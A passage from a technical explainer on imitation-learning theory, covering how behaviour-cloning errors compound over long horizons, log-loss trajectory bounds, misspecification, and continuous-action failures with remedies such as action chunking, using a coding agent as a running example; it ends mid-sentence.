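The theorem doesn't show that the risk of a disaster grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose the engineer never deletes the database, and the coding agent becomes extremely dangerous as soon as it does anything she wouldn't. The agent can't delete the database without first making a mistake, so with T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001 the chance that it ever does so is at most Tε = 0.1. Total harm can grow with the square when the harm repeats. If the agent deleted one customer record at every step from its first mistake onwards, it would delete about 48 records on average, although in nine runs out of ten it would delete none. Linear growth doesn't guarantee safety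 either, because at this error rate Tε reaches 1 after 10,000 steps.

### When the demonstrator could recover

Most mistakes are less final than the ditch. If the coding agent opens the wrong file, the engineer could take over, close it and carry on at almost no cost. *Recoverability* measures this. Let u be the largest increase in the expected remaining cost from one wrong action, if the demonstrator acts from the next step onwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

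$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon',$$

where ε′ is the error rate on the situations that the imitator itself reaches.

The proof replaces the demonstrator with the imitator one step at a time. At first the demonstrator chooses every action, then the imitator chooses the first action, then the first two, and so on until it chooses all T. Each replacement changes who acts at one step, in a situation the imitator reached, and the demonstrator chooses every action after that. The cost can rise only if the two would act differently in that situation, and then by at most u. Adding up the T changes in cost gives the bound.

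If a mistake leads into a ditch with no way out, u can be as large as T, and the cost can again grow with the square of T. If the effect of a mistake shrinks by a tenth at each step under the demonstrator's control, u is on the order of 10 however long the run is.

The theorem can replace a factor of T with u only because it also measures the error rate on the imitator's situations instead of the demonstrator's. If the ditch has an exit that the demonstrator would take immediately, then u = 1. But an imitator trained on recordings in which nobody ever entered the ditch has no examples of taking the exit. If it keeps steering wrongly, its expected cost is still 48. The theorem remains true because ε′ is about 0.048, nearly five hundred times the error rate on the demonstrator's situations, and 1 × 1,000 × 0.048 = 48. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021)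 makes the same point with three small decision problems. Behaviour cloning can reach a cost of T²ε even where the demonstrator would need only one step to recover. If she would need $k$ steps, DAgger can bring the cost down to order kTε, and if recovery is impossible, no method helps.

They also give an example from ordinary driving. A human driver's previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, so a car trained to copy the driver learns to repeat its own last action. If it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking, even though nothing about the road stops it from recovering by pressing the accelerator.

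(Their paper prints Ross and Bagnell's theorem with the error averaged over the imitator's situations. That version is also true, because u is at most T.)

### Easy, hard and in between

The worst case doesn't explain why behaviour cloning often works well in practice. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, assuming for simplicity that demonstrations are unlimited.

In the easy case, the problem is *realizable*, meaning that the class of models being trained contains the demonstrator's policy. Enough data then drives ε to zero, so there are no errors left to compound.

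The other two regimes are *misspecified*, meaning that no model in the class matches the demonstrator exactly, so some error remains however much data the developer collects. In the hard regime, the imitator also reaches situations that the demonstrator never visits, which makes a cost of order T²ε unavoidable unless the developer asks the demonstrator for more labels.

Between these lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. The model is imperfect, but the demonstrator occasionally visits every situation the imitator will meet, and the imitator is at most C times as likely as she is to be in any of them. Its error rate on its own situations is therefore at most Cε, and the recoverability theorem gives an extra cost of at most

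$$\min(TCu\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon).$$

With C = 10, u = 1 and the usual T and ε, this is 1 instead of 100. So a driver who sometimes slides into the ditch and steers out again may be a better teacher than one who never does. Spencer and colleagues propose to remove C as well, by using a simulator to find the situations the imitator reaches too often and giving more weight to recordings of them.

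They intended to test this on standard benchmarks but found that plain cloning left nothing to improve. With 25 demonstrations per task, averaged over seven random seeds, cloning matched the demonstrator's perfect score of 500 at balancing a pole and scored 5,349 against 5,496 on a simulated two-legged walker. The largest shortfall was on a four-legged robot, with 3,353 against 4,186, but both scores varied widely. They generally got reasonable results from cloning where earlier papers had reported poor ones, by training longer or choosing a different kind of network. They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and can't show errors compounding. The demonstrators were also neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which another network can probably copy more closely than it could copy a person, so success on these tasks is weak evidence about how well a network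 would imitate human engineers.

### What more data can and can't fix

The theorem converts a given error rate into a cost, but it doesn't predict a learner's error rate after a given number of demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's tight example, behaviour cloning makes no mistakes after a single demonstration. To find out whether the quadratic growth in cost is a real limit on learning, they ask how well the best possible algorithm can do with N demonstrations.

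Their setting has a finite number S of states, and the demonstrator's rule may differ at every time step. If she acts deterministically, cloning errs only in states that no recording visited at that time step, which account for at most about S/N of her visits. Ross and Bagnell's theorem then gives an extra cost of order ST²/N. Surprisingly, every learning algorithm has an extra cost of at least this order (or of order T, if that is smaller) on some problem, even if it may run its own policy for N episodes and ask the demonstrator what she would do in each state it visits.

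Queries don't help because some states remain unvisited after N episodes. In those states the learner doesn't know what the demonstrator would do or where each action leads, and the problem is constructed so that a wrong guess hurts performance for the rest of the run. This agrees with the recoverability theorem, since u is of order T in such a problem.

Knowing the environment lowers the extra cost. If the learner knows how every action changes the state and the demonstrator is deterministic, an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues has an extra cost at most of order $ST^{3/2}/N$. It copies the demonstrator wherever the recordings show what she did, and elsewhere it chooses actions so that the states it visits resemble those she visits. With 100 states and 1,000 steps, and ignoring constants, the learner needs 100 million demonstrations in general to reach an expected extra cost of 1, but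 about 3 million if it knows the environment.

How well these limits apply to a coding agent depends largely on the assumption that the rule can change at every time step. Under that assumption, seeing what the demonstrator does at step 500 gives no information about step 501. A neural network uses the same weights at every step, so each recorded session gives it many examples of the same rule. Foster and colleagues show that sharing weights across steps can remove the dependence on the horizon under further conditions.

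### Telling the regimes apart in practice

A developer can start by plotting held-out error against the amount of training data. If the error keeps falling towards zero as the developer adds demonstrations and enlarges the model, the problem looks realizable. If it levels off above zero, that suggests misspecification, though log loss levels off above zero even without misspecification if the demonstrator acts at random.

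To see whether errors persist, the evaluator needs the imitator's own runs and a way to mark the actions that the demonstrator would reject. The evaluator can then plot the error rate against the number of steps since the first mistake. The area under this curve is the number of further mistakes that the first one leads to. If the curve drops straight back to ε, total cost grows like Tε. If it starts at 0.5 and halves every ten steps, each first mistake leads to about 7.5 more, and a run of 1,000 steps with ε = 0.0001 has an expected cost of about 0.8. A Goldilocks problem should produce a falling curve like this. In the hard regime, the curve can stay near 1 until the run ends, which gives the expected cost of 48 in the ditch example.

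A curve that stays high can mean that recovery is impossible or that the imitator never learned how to recover. We can tell which by having the demonstrator take over immediately after a mistake and comparing the cost of the rest of the run with that of runs without the mistake. If the demonstrator recovers at little extra cost, u is small and labels on the imitator's own situations are worth collecting. If the demonstrator can't recover either, for example because the mistake deleted a database, only preventing the first mistake will help.

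The plot can also be misleading because both first and later mistakes are more common on difficult tasks. The error rate would therefore rise after a first mistake even if mistakes had no effect on later ones. A fairer test inserts a wrong action at a random step and compares the rest of that run with a second run that continues from the same point without the wrong action.

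## What training on log loss guarantees about whole trajectories

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the per-step error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead start from the training data. They treat each recorded session as a single observation and bound the distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole sessions after training on n sessions. In the realizable case, the bound for behaviour cloning with log loss shrinks as n grows and does not depend explicitly on T.

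### One session, one observation

The environment terms in a session's probability are the same for every candidate policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss, summed over all steps and sessions, is also the one that makes the recorded sessions most probable. Training on log loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of the whole trajectory distribution, and statisticians have long known how fast such estimates converge. Let Π be a finite set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

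$$H^2(P,Q)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

To prove the bound, let $Q'$ be the trajectory distribution of one wrong candidate. For a session drawn from $P$, expanding the square in the definition of $H^2$ shows that the expected value of $\sqrt{Q'/P}$ is at most $1-H^2(P,Q')/2$. The sessions are independent, so the product of these square roots over all n sessions has an expected value of at most $e^{-nH^2/2}$. The candidate can have a lower log loss on the recordings than the demonstrator's own policy only if that product reaches 1, and a non-negative quantity reaches 1 with probability no greater than its mean. Summing these probabilities over all the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate further from $P$ than the bound has a lower log loss than the demonstrator's policy. The proof uses only the probabilities of whole sessions, so the steps within a session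 can depend on one another in any way.

With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 recorded sessions, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.0034, whether a session has 300 steps or 300,000.

A neural network has far more than a million possible settings. If every setting of a billion 16-bit weights counts as a separate policy, ln|Π| is about 11 billion, and the bound puts no meaningful limit on the error until the developer has recorded more than 11 billion sessions. Trained networks generalise much better than this count implies. Foster and colleagues also cover infinite classes by treating policies that differ only slightly as one, but for a real agent the formula is mostly useful for showing how the error scales with n and T.

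### The chance of ever disagreeing

If the demonstrator is deterministic and the total cost of a session ranges from 0 to R, the main theorem is

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le 4R\,H^2(P,Q).$$

With R = 300 minutes and a squared distance of 0.0034, the extra time is at most about 4 minutes per session. A simpler bound, based on total variation being at most H, gives 17 minutes. The ratio between the two bounds grows with more data, because a hundred times as many recordings divide the first by 100 but the second by only 10.

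The proof uses a distance between two policies, defined over the whole session. We run one policy and, at every step, also sample the action the other policy would take, without carrying it out. The distance, ρ, is the probability that the two actions differ at any step in the session. The proof has three steps.

1. The extra cost is at most Rρ, because sessions without any disagreement are at least as likely under either policy acting alone, and a session with a disagreement costs at most R.
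2. It makes no difference which policy is in control. The probability that the two agree throughout is
$$1-\rho=\sum_{\tau}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)\,\hat\pi(a_t\mid h_t),$$
and swapping the policies leaves this product unchanged.
3. When the demonstrator is deterministic, ρ is at most 4H².

The second step removes the penalty for covariate shift. In the ditch example, the average error rate was nearly five hundred times higher on the imitator's histories than on the demonstrator's. But the chance of at least one disagreement is 0.095 on both sets of histories, because only the first disagreement counts and the imitator and demonstrator share a history until then.

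Because of this symmetry, an evaluator can estimate ρ from a deterministic demonstrator's logs alone. Here ρ is 1 minus the probability that the imitator gives to the whole sequence of actions in a recorded session, averaged over sessions. If that average is 0.97 on held-out sessions, the imitator will do something the demonstrator would not have done in about 3 percent of its own sessions.

The third step is easy to check, and its constant 4 is larger than necessary. Whenever the imitator departs from a deterministic demonstrator, it produces a session that has probability zero under $P$, which adds $(\sqrt{Q}-0)^2=Q$ to the squared Hellinger distance. Together these sessions add ρ, so ρ is at most H², and the extra cost in the example is at most 1 minute. Little beyond the constant can be improved, because Foster and colleagues prove that for any two policies some cost function, which may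 depend on the full history, makes the difference in cost at least RH²/6.

### A demonstrator who acts at random

This argument fails for a random demonstrator, because ρ is no longer zero even for a perfect copy. Two engineers who each toss a coin between "start" and "begin" will soon disagree. Foster and colleagues therefore use a different proof, and the resulting bound on the extra cost is, up to constants and a logarithm,

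$$\sigma H+R\,H^2.$$

Here σ² is the sum over steps of how much the demonstrator's random choices change her expected remaining cost. This sum is never more than the variance of her total cost, so σ is at most R and the bound has no explicit T. But the bound's first term contains H instead of H², so that term shrinks only as 1/√n.

To see why, suppose the engineer starts each session by tossing a coin to choose between two approaches, one of which takes 300 minutes longer. After 10,000 recordings, the imitator's estimate of the probability that she picks the slower approach is typically off by 0.005, which shifts the expected session time by 1.5 minutes in either direction. Halving this error takes four times as many recordings. If she always chose the same approach, one recording would be enough to learn which. If the two approaches took equally long, misjudging the probability would not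 change the expected time and σ would be zero, so harmless variation in wording does not add to σ however much KL it produces.

Foster and colleagues prove that the slow rate is unavoidable. Even with only two candidate policies and three states, every algorithm has an extra cost of order σ/√n with probability at least 1/8 on some problem. If each step can cost 1, σ can be as large as T, in which case the developer needs on the order of T² recordings. If no single choice raises or lowers the demonstrator's expected remaining cost by more than u, the developer needs only on the order of u²T.

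### What became of the square

The older analysis also has a learning step. After n recordings, the average error rate per step is of order ln|Π|/n, and converting that rate into a bound on the performance gap multiplies it by RT. Neither step can be improved on its own, but the combined bound is too large by a factor of T because the two steps have different worst cases.

Suppose one session in 1,000 takes place on an unfamiliar server, where the imitator gets all 300 calls wrong. Its average error rate is 0.001, so Tε is 0.3, but it disagrees with the engineer in only one session in 1,000. An imitator with the same error rate spread evenly over all sessions would disagree with her in about 26 percent of them. About a quarter of the recordings would be evidence against it, and training would have rejected it long before n reached 10,000. So the errors that remain after training must either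 cluster in a few sessions or become rarer per step as sessions get longer.

The other half of the explanation is *parameter sharing*, which means using the same adjustable numbers at every time step, as a transformer does. Without it, the bound can depend on T again, because ln|Π| grows with T. With 100 states and four actions, there are $4^{100}$ possible deterministic rules, so if the same rule applies at every time step, ln|Π| is about 139. If each of 1,000 steps has its own rule, ln|Π| is about 139,000. To bring the squared Hellinger distance down to 0.01 with δ = 0.05, the developer needs about 28,000 recordings in the first case and 28 million in the second.

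| Order of the extra cost | Whole session costs at most R | Each step can cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, shared parameters | R ln\|Π\| / n | T ln\|Π\| / n |
| Deterministic, a separate rule per step | RT ln\|Π₁\| / n | T² ln\|Π₁\| / n |
| Random, shared parameters | R √(ln\|Π\| / n) | T √(ln\|Π\| / n) |

Here Π₁ is the set of candidate rules for a single step. The second row agrees with the quadratic lower limit of Rajaraman and colleagues, who did not assume sharing. Even with sharing, some dependence on T can remain. With infinitely many candidates, ln|Π| is usually replaced by a quantity that grows with the logarithm of T, and for very flexible classes it can grow faster.

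The choice of loss matters less than the paper's emphasis on log loss might suggest. Foster and colleagues show that counting wrong actions gives the same rate if the demonstrator and all the candidates are deterministic and training finds a policy with no errors on the recordings. They argue that log loss is more robust when training stops short of the optimum, because a shortfall of s adds about Rs to the extra cost, compared with up to RTs for counting errors. But they measure the shortfall per session for log loss and per step for counting errors. By the chain rule, per-step excesses in log loss add up over a session, so an excess of 0.0001 nats per step comes to 0.1 nats over 1,000 steps, and the bound can again grow with T. An evaluator who finds that κ stays constant as sessions get longer therefore cannot use the theorem to argue that the total stays constant too.

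### Why asking the demonstrator may not help

Foster and colleagues show that when parameters are shared and the problem is realizable, no method of querying the demonstrator, including DAgger, can improve on plain cloning on every such problem.

Their example can be adapted to the coding agent with small changes. Each session takes place on one of two servers, and the rare one appears in one session out of n on average. Two candidate engineers behave identically on the common server but make opposite decisions on the rare one, where each wrong decision carries a penalty of 1. Mistakes are fully recoverable, since the next right decision carries no penalty. After n sessions, there is about a 37 percent chance that the rare server has never appeared. The learner then has to guess which engineer to imitate there, and a wrong guess adds a penalty of T in one session out of n on average. For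 at least one of the two engineers, the expected extra penalty is therefore at least about 0.18T/n. Letting the learner ask questions doesn't help, because it can't choose the server and has nothing to ask about until the rare one appears.

This is a worst-case statement, and the same paper describes problems where interaction helps a lot. In one, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern that is very hard to copy, but a simple second action makes up for any first action. An offline learner has to learn the pattern, while one that can ask questions only has to learn the correction. In another, the learner can steer to a state the demonstrator never visits, which reveals which policy she follows. Foster and colleagues call these constructions somewhat contrived, but they expect interaction to help in practice for reasons their assumptions leave out, including misspecification.

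In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. The teacher was almost always right, and plain cloning learned fastest of the five methods they compared, as the theory predicts. But on GSM-8K, a set of mathematics word problems, a student with 270 million parameters learned from a teacher with a billion, and every method that used the student's own attempts clearly beat cloning. A student that small may be unable to represent the teacher's policy, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

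They also point out that the guarantee is about matching the recorded demonstrator, including her slips. If she slips at random on 1 percent of steps and the developer wants an agent that performs as she would without slips, the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to $0.99^{-T}$ in the worst case, where $T$ is the number of steps. That is a factor of about 20 over 300 steps and 23,000 over 1,000.

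### Experiments with horizons up to 500

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training a neural network to act as the demonstrator, recording it for a chosen number of steps, and training a second network of the same design from scratch on the recordings. They rescaled the reward so that the demonstrator's average total reward was at most 1 at every horizon.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for moving forward. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the policy uses screen images to choose among nine actions. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's shortfall barely changed on Walker2d and shrank somewhat on BeamRider. The researchers suggest this is because longer recordings contain more examples of the same rule, since n recordings of T steps provide nT pairs of a situation and an action.

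Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Walker2d. In each state, the demonstrator chose one exact movement from a continuous range, and an imitator that draws from a bell curve has zero probability of matching it exactly. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises results showing that neither log loss nor error counting is enough to imitate a deterministic demonstrator with continuous actions. The good result on Walker2d therefore depends on something else, perhaps on how well the simulated body tolerates small errors.

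The text experiment most resembles language modeling, but its result is less clear. A small six-layer transformer with the GPT-2 design received a string of opening and closing brackets of three kinds and had to finish it in exactly T symbols, with every bracket correctly closed. The reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of recordings fixed, the imitator did worse as T grew.

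Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder as the strings get longer, so that a larger policy class is needed to represent the demonstrator's policy. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the network's weights also grows with T. In a driving game where the car had to avoid obstacles, both this measure and the shortfall grew only slightly. That fits their explanation, but the measure is a rough proxy and the evidence comes from only two tasks. The cause may matter little for predicting how an agent will do on longer tasks, because longer software projects are usually harder too.

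They similarly expect that when errors accumulate in long texts from language models, the cause is the architecture, the data or the optimisation rather than next-token prediction itself. This counters the claim that the training objective makes failure inevitable, but it does not guarantee that a particular model has a small trajectory error.

An estimate of the squared Hellinger distance between whole trajectories can also help evaluate an imitator. On Walker2d, with 500 recordings of 500 steps each, this estimate tracked the imitator's reward well throughout training. When the researchers trained on squared error instead of log loss, some versions of the network had nearly the same validation loss but quite different rewards, and the estimated distance still distinguished them.

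### Events that the demonstrator never causes

For a disaster that never happens under the demonstrator, the Hellinger bound is much stronger than the one from total variation. Let E be such an event, for instance the deletion of the production database. Every session in E has probability zero under $P$, so

$$H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2\;\ge\;\sum_{\tau\in E}Q(\tau)=Q(E).$$

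The imitator's probability of causing the event is therefore at most the squared Hellinger distance, which after training is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. In the running example, this bound is 0.0034 per session, whereas total variation alone would give a bound of 0.058. The derivation also holds if the demonstrator chooses her words and commands randomly, as long as she never deletes the database.

The recordings can support such a bound because each session without a deletion is slight evidence against any candidate that sometimes deletes. In the earlier example, one recording of a million steps favoured a safe copy of the engineer over a dangerous imitator by only 2.7 to 1. Twenty such recordings would favour the safe copy by about 485 million to 1.

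If the event has a small probability p under the demonstrator, the same reasoning gives

$$Q(E)\le\big(\sqrt p+H\big)^2\le 2p+2H^2.$$

An engineer who deletes the database in 0.03 percent of sessions would then have an imitator that does so in at most 0.57 percent. (The paper prints a lemma that would give 2p + H², but this fails when, for example, the two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04 and the sessions differ in no other way.)

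### A million-step guarantee needs million-step recordings

In all these bounds, n counts complete trajectories of length T, so a guarantee for runs of a million steps requires recordings of a million steps each. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the developer needs about 3,400 such recordings, or 3.4 billion steps in total, to limit the chance of a forbidden event to 1 percent per run.

Using shorter recordings doesn't avoid the need for so much recorded work. Suppose the million steps consist of about 3,300 separate sessions of 300 calls, each starting afresh. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, the bound for a single session must be about 0.000003, which takes 11 million recorded sessions, or again about 3.4 billion calls. An engineer who completes 1,000 such sessions a year would need about 11,000 years to record them. The number of recordings the theorem requires doesn't depend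 on T, but the total amount of recorded work still does.

Splitting the run into sessions also assumes that each session starts afresh. If the agent carries its history from one session to the next, then at call 50,000 it acts on a history unlike anything in a 300-call recording, and the guarantee for short sessions does not limit what it does there.

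## Conditions under which error grows with the horizon again

The guarantee for log loss has no explicit dependence on the horizon T because it assumes that one of the candidate models copies the demonstrator exactly. If none of them does, the trajectory error can grow in proportion to T. If the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, even a well-trained imitator never matches them exactly, and small errors can grow exponentially with T.

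### Why log loss can select the worse model

Rohatgi and colleagues measure misspecification by ε², the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator and the best model in the class, taken over a whole session rather than a single step. They show that training on log loss can return a model whose squared distance from the demonstrator is of order min(1, ε²T), however much data the developer collects. If ε² is 0.0001, and ignoring constants, this squared distance is 0.03 for sessions of 300 steps and 1 for sessions of 10,000.

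The example has only two candidate models, and we can adapt it to the coding agent. One session in 10,000 takes place on an old server, where the engineer needs different commands for all her calls. Candidate A copies her perfectly everywhere else, but on the old server it gives each of her calls a probability of only 1 in 100. Candidate B copies her perfectly, including on the old server, except in one common type of session. In those sessions, which make up 14 percent of the total, it gets the first call wrong one time in five.

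| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that depart from hers | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.030 |
| Log loss per session of 300 calls (nats) | 0.138 | 0.031 |
| Log loss per session of 30 calls (nats) | 0.014 | 0.031 |

B is about 150 times further from the engineer than A, but with sessions of 300 calls it has the lower log loss, so training selects it. More recordings only make that choice more certain. With sessions of 30 calls, training would select A, and the choice switches to B at 68 calls.

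Log loss and squared Hellinger distance differ in how much weight they give a session that the model has practically no chance of producing. A single session on the old server adds 300 × ln 100, or about 1,382 nats, to A's log loss, and a session twice as long would add twice as much. The same session adds at most 2 to the squared Hellinger distance, because once a model has practically no chance of producing a session, it makes no difference how many steps it would get wrong. Log loss therefore favours a model that does worse in common sessions if this avoids an enormous loss in a rare one. As sessions get longer, a model can do worse in a larger number of common sessions and still have the lower log loss.

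The problem gets worse as A assigns lower probabilities to the engineer's calls on the old server. If A gave each of those calls a probability of one in 300 trillion, training would select B even if B had a one-in-five chance of getting the first call wrong in nearly every session.

The example describes a network that has no spare capacity, or is missing some information, and so can only reduce one fault by allowing another. A network with spare capacity would correct both faults, and real developers don't choose between two fixed models.

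### How much of the growth is avoidable

Rohatgi and colleagues compare training methods by their *approximation ratio*. A method has ratio C if, with enough data, the model it returns has a squared distance at most C times that of the best model in the class. In the two-candidate example, log loss has a ratio of about 150.

In principle, the ratio need not depend on T. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator achieves a constant ratio, which is 68 in the proof. It compares two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole recorded session, then converts that ratio into a score between −1 and 1 so that no single session can dominate. In the example, the old server adds an average of 0.0001 per session to the score against A, while the common sessions add 0.0078 to the score against B, so the method selects A. The recordings evidently contain enough information to find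 the better model. But applying the method to a large network requires searching for the model that does best against its strongest rival, and every comparison involves a product of T ratios. Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical.

For log loss itself, they prove a ratio of about T ln W, up to constants, as long as no candidate ever gives an action less than 1/W of the demonstrator's probability. The factor T arises because log loss adds up the error at every step, and the error at each of the T steps can be about as large as the distance for the whole session. They also offer two practical improvements:

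- The developer can train several models on separate parts of the recordings and choose among them with the ρ-estimator, which is cheap for a handful of candidates. This protects against an unlucky sample. For a failure probability of 5 percent, their recipe needs about eight parts and four models.
- When the demonstrator is another model, the developer can mix a tiny share of its probability into the imitator's before taking the logarithm. With 10,000 recordings of 300 steps, no step can then cost more than about 21 nats. The ratio is about T, up to logarithms, even if some candidates give the demonstrator's actions a probability of zero.

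They also prove that any method that fits the model by minimising a sum of per-step losses has a ratio of at least order T on some problem, even with unlimited data. The proof assumes that each step has its own parameters, whereas a transformer shares parameters across steps. More importantly, the best model in the proof is at a distance of only $2^{-T}$ from the demonstrator. For 300 steps that is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which is still negligible when multiplied by 300. The two-candidate example is therefore better evidence that the growth can matter in practice.

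Rohatgi and colleagues study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the final layer. They prove that no fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for such models, even one that avoids per-step losses, can keep the ratio constant or limit its growth to a power of ln T. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that it is hard to recover a hidden odd-or-even rule from examples when some of the answers are wrong. The result doesn't rule out a ratio of, say, √T, and it doesn't cover developers who can read the demonstrator's probabilities. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the paper describes an algorithm that treats K tokens at a time and has a ratio of order T/K, but its running time rises steeply with K.

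### Why models that imitate people are probably misspecified

Rohatgi and colleagues give limited capacity as one reason to expect misspecification in language models. A fixed-size network has to represent the distribution of all text on the internet, or a small student model has to represent a much larger teacher.

Another reason is that the model lacks information the engineer had. The engineer remembers last month's outage and can see a chat window that the logs don't record. A longer context can help if a fact appeared early in the session but dropped out of the model's context before it mattered. If the fact never entered the logs, training on them can't supply it. The measured error may still be zero, as it was for the imitator that deployed at random because its input didn't show whether the server was up.

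For language models, ε² may be too large for the theorems to give a useful bound. An agent with its own style of naming variables is already close to the maximum distance of 2, and multiplying that by any ratio doesn't usefully limit the error. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt whether their measure of misspecification is meaningful for training language models on general text, and leave finding a better one as an open problem. Their results are therefore a reason not to assume that a language-model agent's error is independent of T, but they don't predict how fast the error will grow.

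A developer can look for misspecification in the held-out loss. If a loss that has levelled off drops again when the developer enlarges the model or lengthens its context, misspecification caused at least part of the remaining loss. To check for the failure in the example, the developer can sort held-out sessions by loss. If a tiny fraction of them determines which of two trained models has the lower average loss, it is worth comparing the models again with a bounded score such as the ρ-estimator's.

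### Continuous actions and exact matching

All the bounds so far treat every wrong action the same, however small the error. That makes sense for words and commands but not for steering angles. Suppose the demonstrator's position on the road fixes her steering angle at exactly 3.7 degrees, and the imitator steers at 3.70001. At that step, the total variation is 1, the squared Hellinger distance is 2 and the KL divergence is infinite. All three would be the same if the imitator steered into a ditch.

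In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider a demonstrator whose action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes abruptly as that number varies. A learner can predict the action to within about 1/n from n exact examples, but in the worst case it almost never matches the action exactly, however large n is. Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound, where ε is the probability of a mismatch, still holds, but with ε equal to 1 it only limits the total loss to T², and the loss over a run can't exceed T anyway.

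We therefore have to measure how large each error is, and then ask what becomes of it. Suppose every step adds an error of 0.000001 to the vehicle's position and multiplies the error already there by a factor g. After T steps the error is

$$e_T=10^{-6}\,\big(1+g+g^2+\dots+g^{T-1}\big)=10^{-6}\,\frac{g^T-1}{g-1}.$$

| Steps | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0012 |
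| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 1,899 |

With g = 1.1, the error passes 1 at step 121. Better training that makes the per-step error ten times smaller delays that point by only 24 steps. In the earlier ditch example, by contrast, an error rate ten times lower let the vehicle run ten times as long at the same risk.

### Exponential growth in a stable environment

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that g can exceed 1 even when the environment damps disturbances and the demonstrator corrects them. In their problems, any disturbance dies away exponentially if nobody reacts to it (the system is *open-loop stable*), and it also dies away if the demonstrator is in control, but the imitator can still make it grow.

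Their construction uses two machines that look identical in the recordings. Each has two coordinates, which we can call drift, d, and tilt, s. With one choice of the paper's parameters, and with u and v as the control inputs, the machines follow these rules:

$$\text{Machine 1:}\quad d'=1.5\,d+0.75\,s+u,\qquad s'=-0.75\,d+v$$
$$\text{Machine 2:}\quad d'=-0.875\,d+0.75\,s+u,\qquad s'=v$$

The recordings of this behaviour start with some tilt and no drift. On both machines, the demonstrator sets u to −0.75s, which cancels the push from the tilt, so no drift appears. The imitator learns to do the same.

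On machine 1, however, the tilt helps limit drift. Without any control, drift would by itself grow by half at each step, but it also produces a tilt that pushes it back, and both die out. An imitator that cancels the tilt's push has to correct drift itself, and no recording shows how. To stop drift from growing, it must subtract between 0.5 and 2.5 times the drift at each step on machine 1, but at most 0.125 times the drift on machine 2. The best compromise multiplies the drift by about 1.19 per step on both machines, so an initial drift of 0.000001 passes 1 after 81 steps. The initial drift comes from another part of the problem, where the demonstrator follows a complicated curve that the imitator can learn only approximately.

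Doing nothing would keep either machine stable, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator. An imitator able to identify which machine it was on could also avoid the problem by applying the right correction.

The general theorem covers every method that learns only from recordings and returns a smooth policy, possibly with random noise that has the same distribution in every situation. For each such method, there is a problem on which the extra cost over $T$ steps is at least of order $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's own data, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 39 billion at 500, so the ceiling applies long before 500 steps. If the environment is unstable without control, the factor can be $2^T$, and no form of policy avoids it.

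These are worst cases, built so that the recordings omit exactly what the imitator needs. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrator's runs spread widely enough around her usual path.

In experiments with networks trained on a version of this construction, the imitator performed worse on its own runs as training went on, even though its validation loss fell. Random control inputs did better than every learned policy, because the system recovers by itself from random pushes.

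### Action chunking and noise injection

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics researchers already use. One is *action chunking*, in which the imitator looks at the situation, chooses several actions and carries them out before looking again. It can't react to its own errors during a chunk, so an open-loop stable environment has time to damp them.

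Suppose the environment shrinks an error by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the imitator multiplies the error by 5 each time it observes the state and reacts. If it observes the state at every step, the error grows 4.5-fold per step. If it acts in chunks of 16 steps and observes the state only once per chunk, the environment shrinks the error to 0.185 of its size between observations. The error is then multiplied by 5 × 0.185, or about 0.93, per chunk, so it shrinks over time. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier, so an imitator that multiplied errors by 50 would need chunks of only 38 steps.

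Zhang and colleagues prove that with sufficiently long chunks of actions, the squared deviation summed over a run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrator's data, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon T. This guarantee requires the imitator to carry out each whole chunk, so it doesn't apply if the imitator predicts sixteen actions but looks again after the first. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 recordings, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions the model was trained to predict mattered much less. With longer chunks, the robot also reacts later to anything unexpected, so there is little reason to make them longer than stability requires.

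Chunking relies on an environment that recovers by itself. For environments that recover less readily, Zhang and colleagues recommend *noise injection*. The demonstrator acts as usual, and the machine adds a small random disturbance to each command before carrying it out. The recording keeps the command she intended, so it shows how she corrects small deviations. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose, though he had to compute the corrections rather than record them.

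The size of the disturbance, σ, involves a compromise. For an imitator trained only on disturbed runs, one of the bounds in the paper is proportional to

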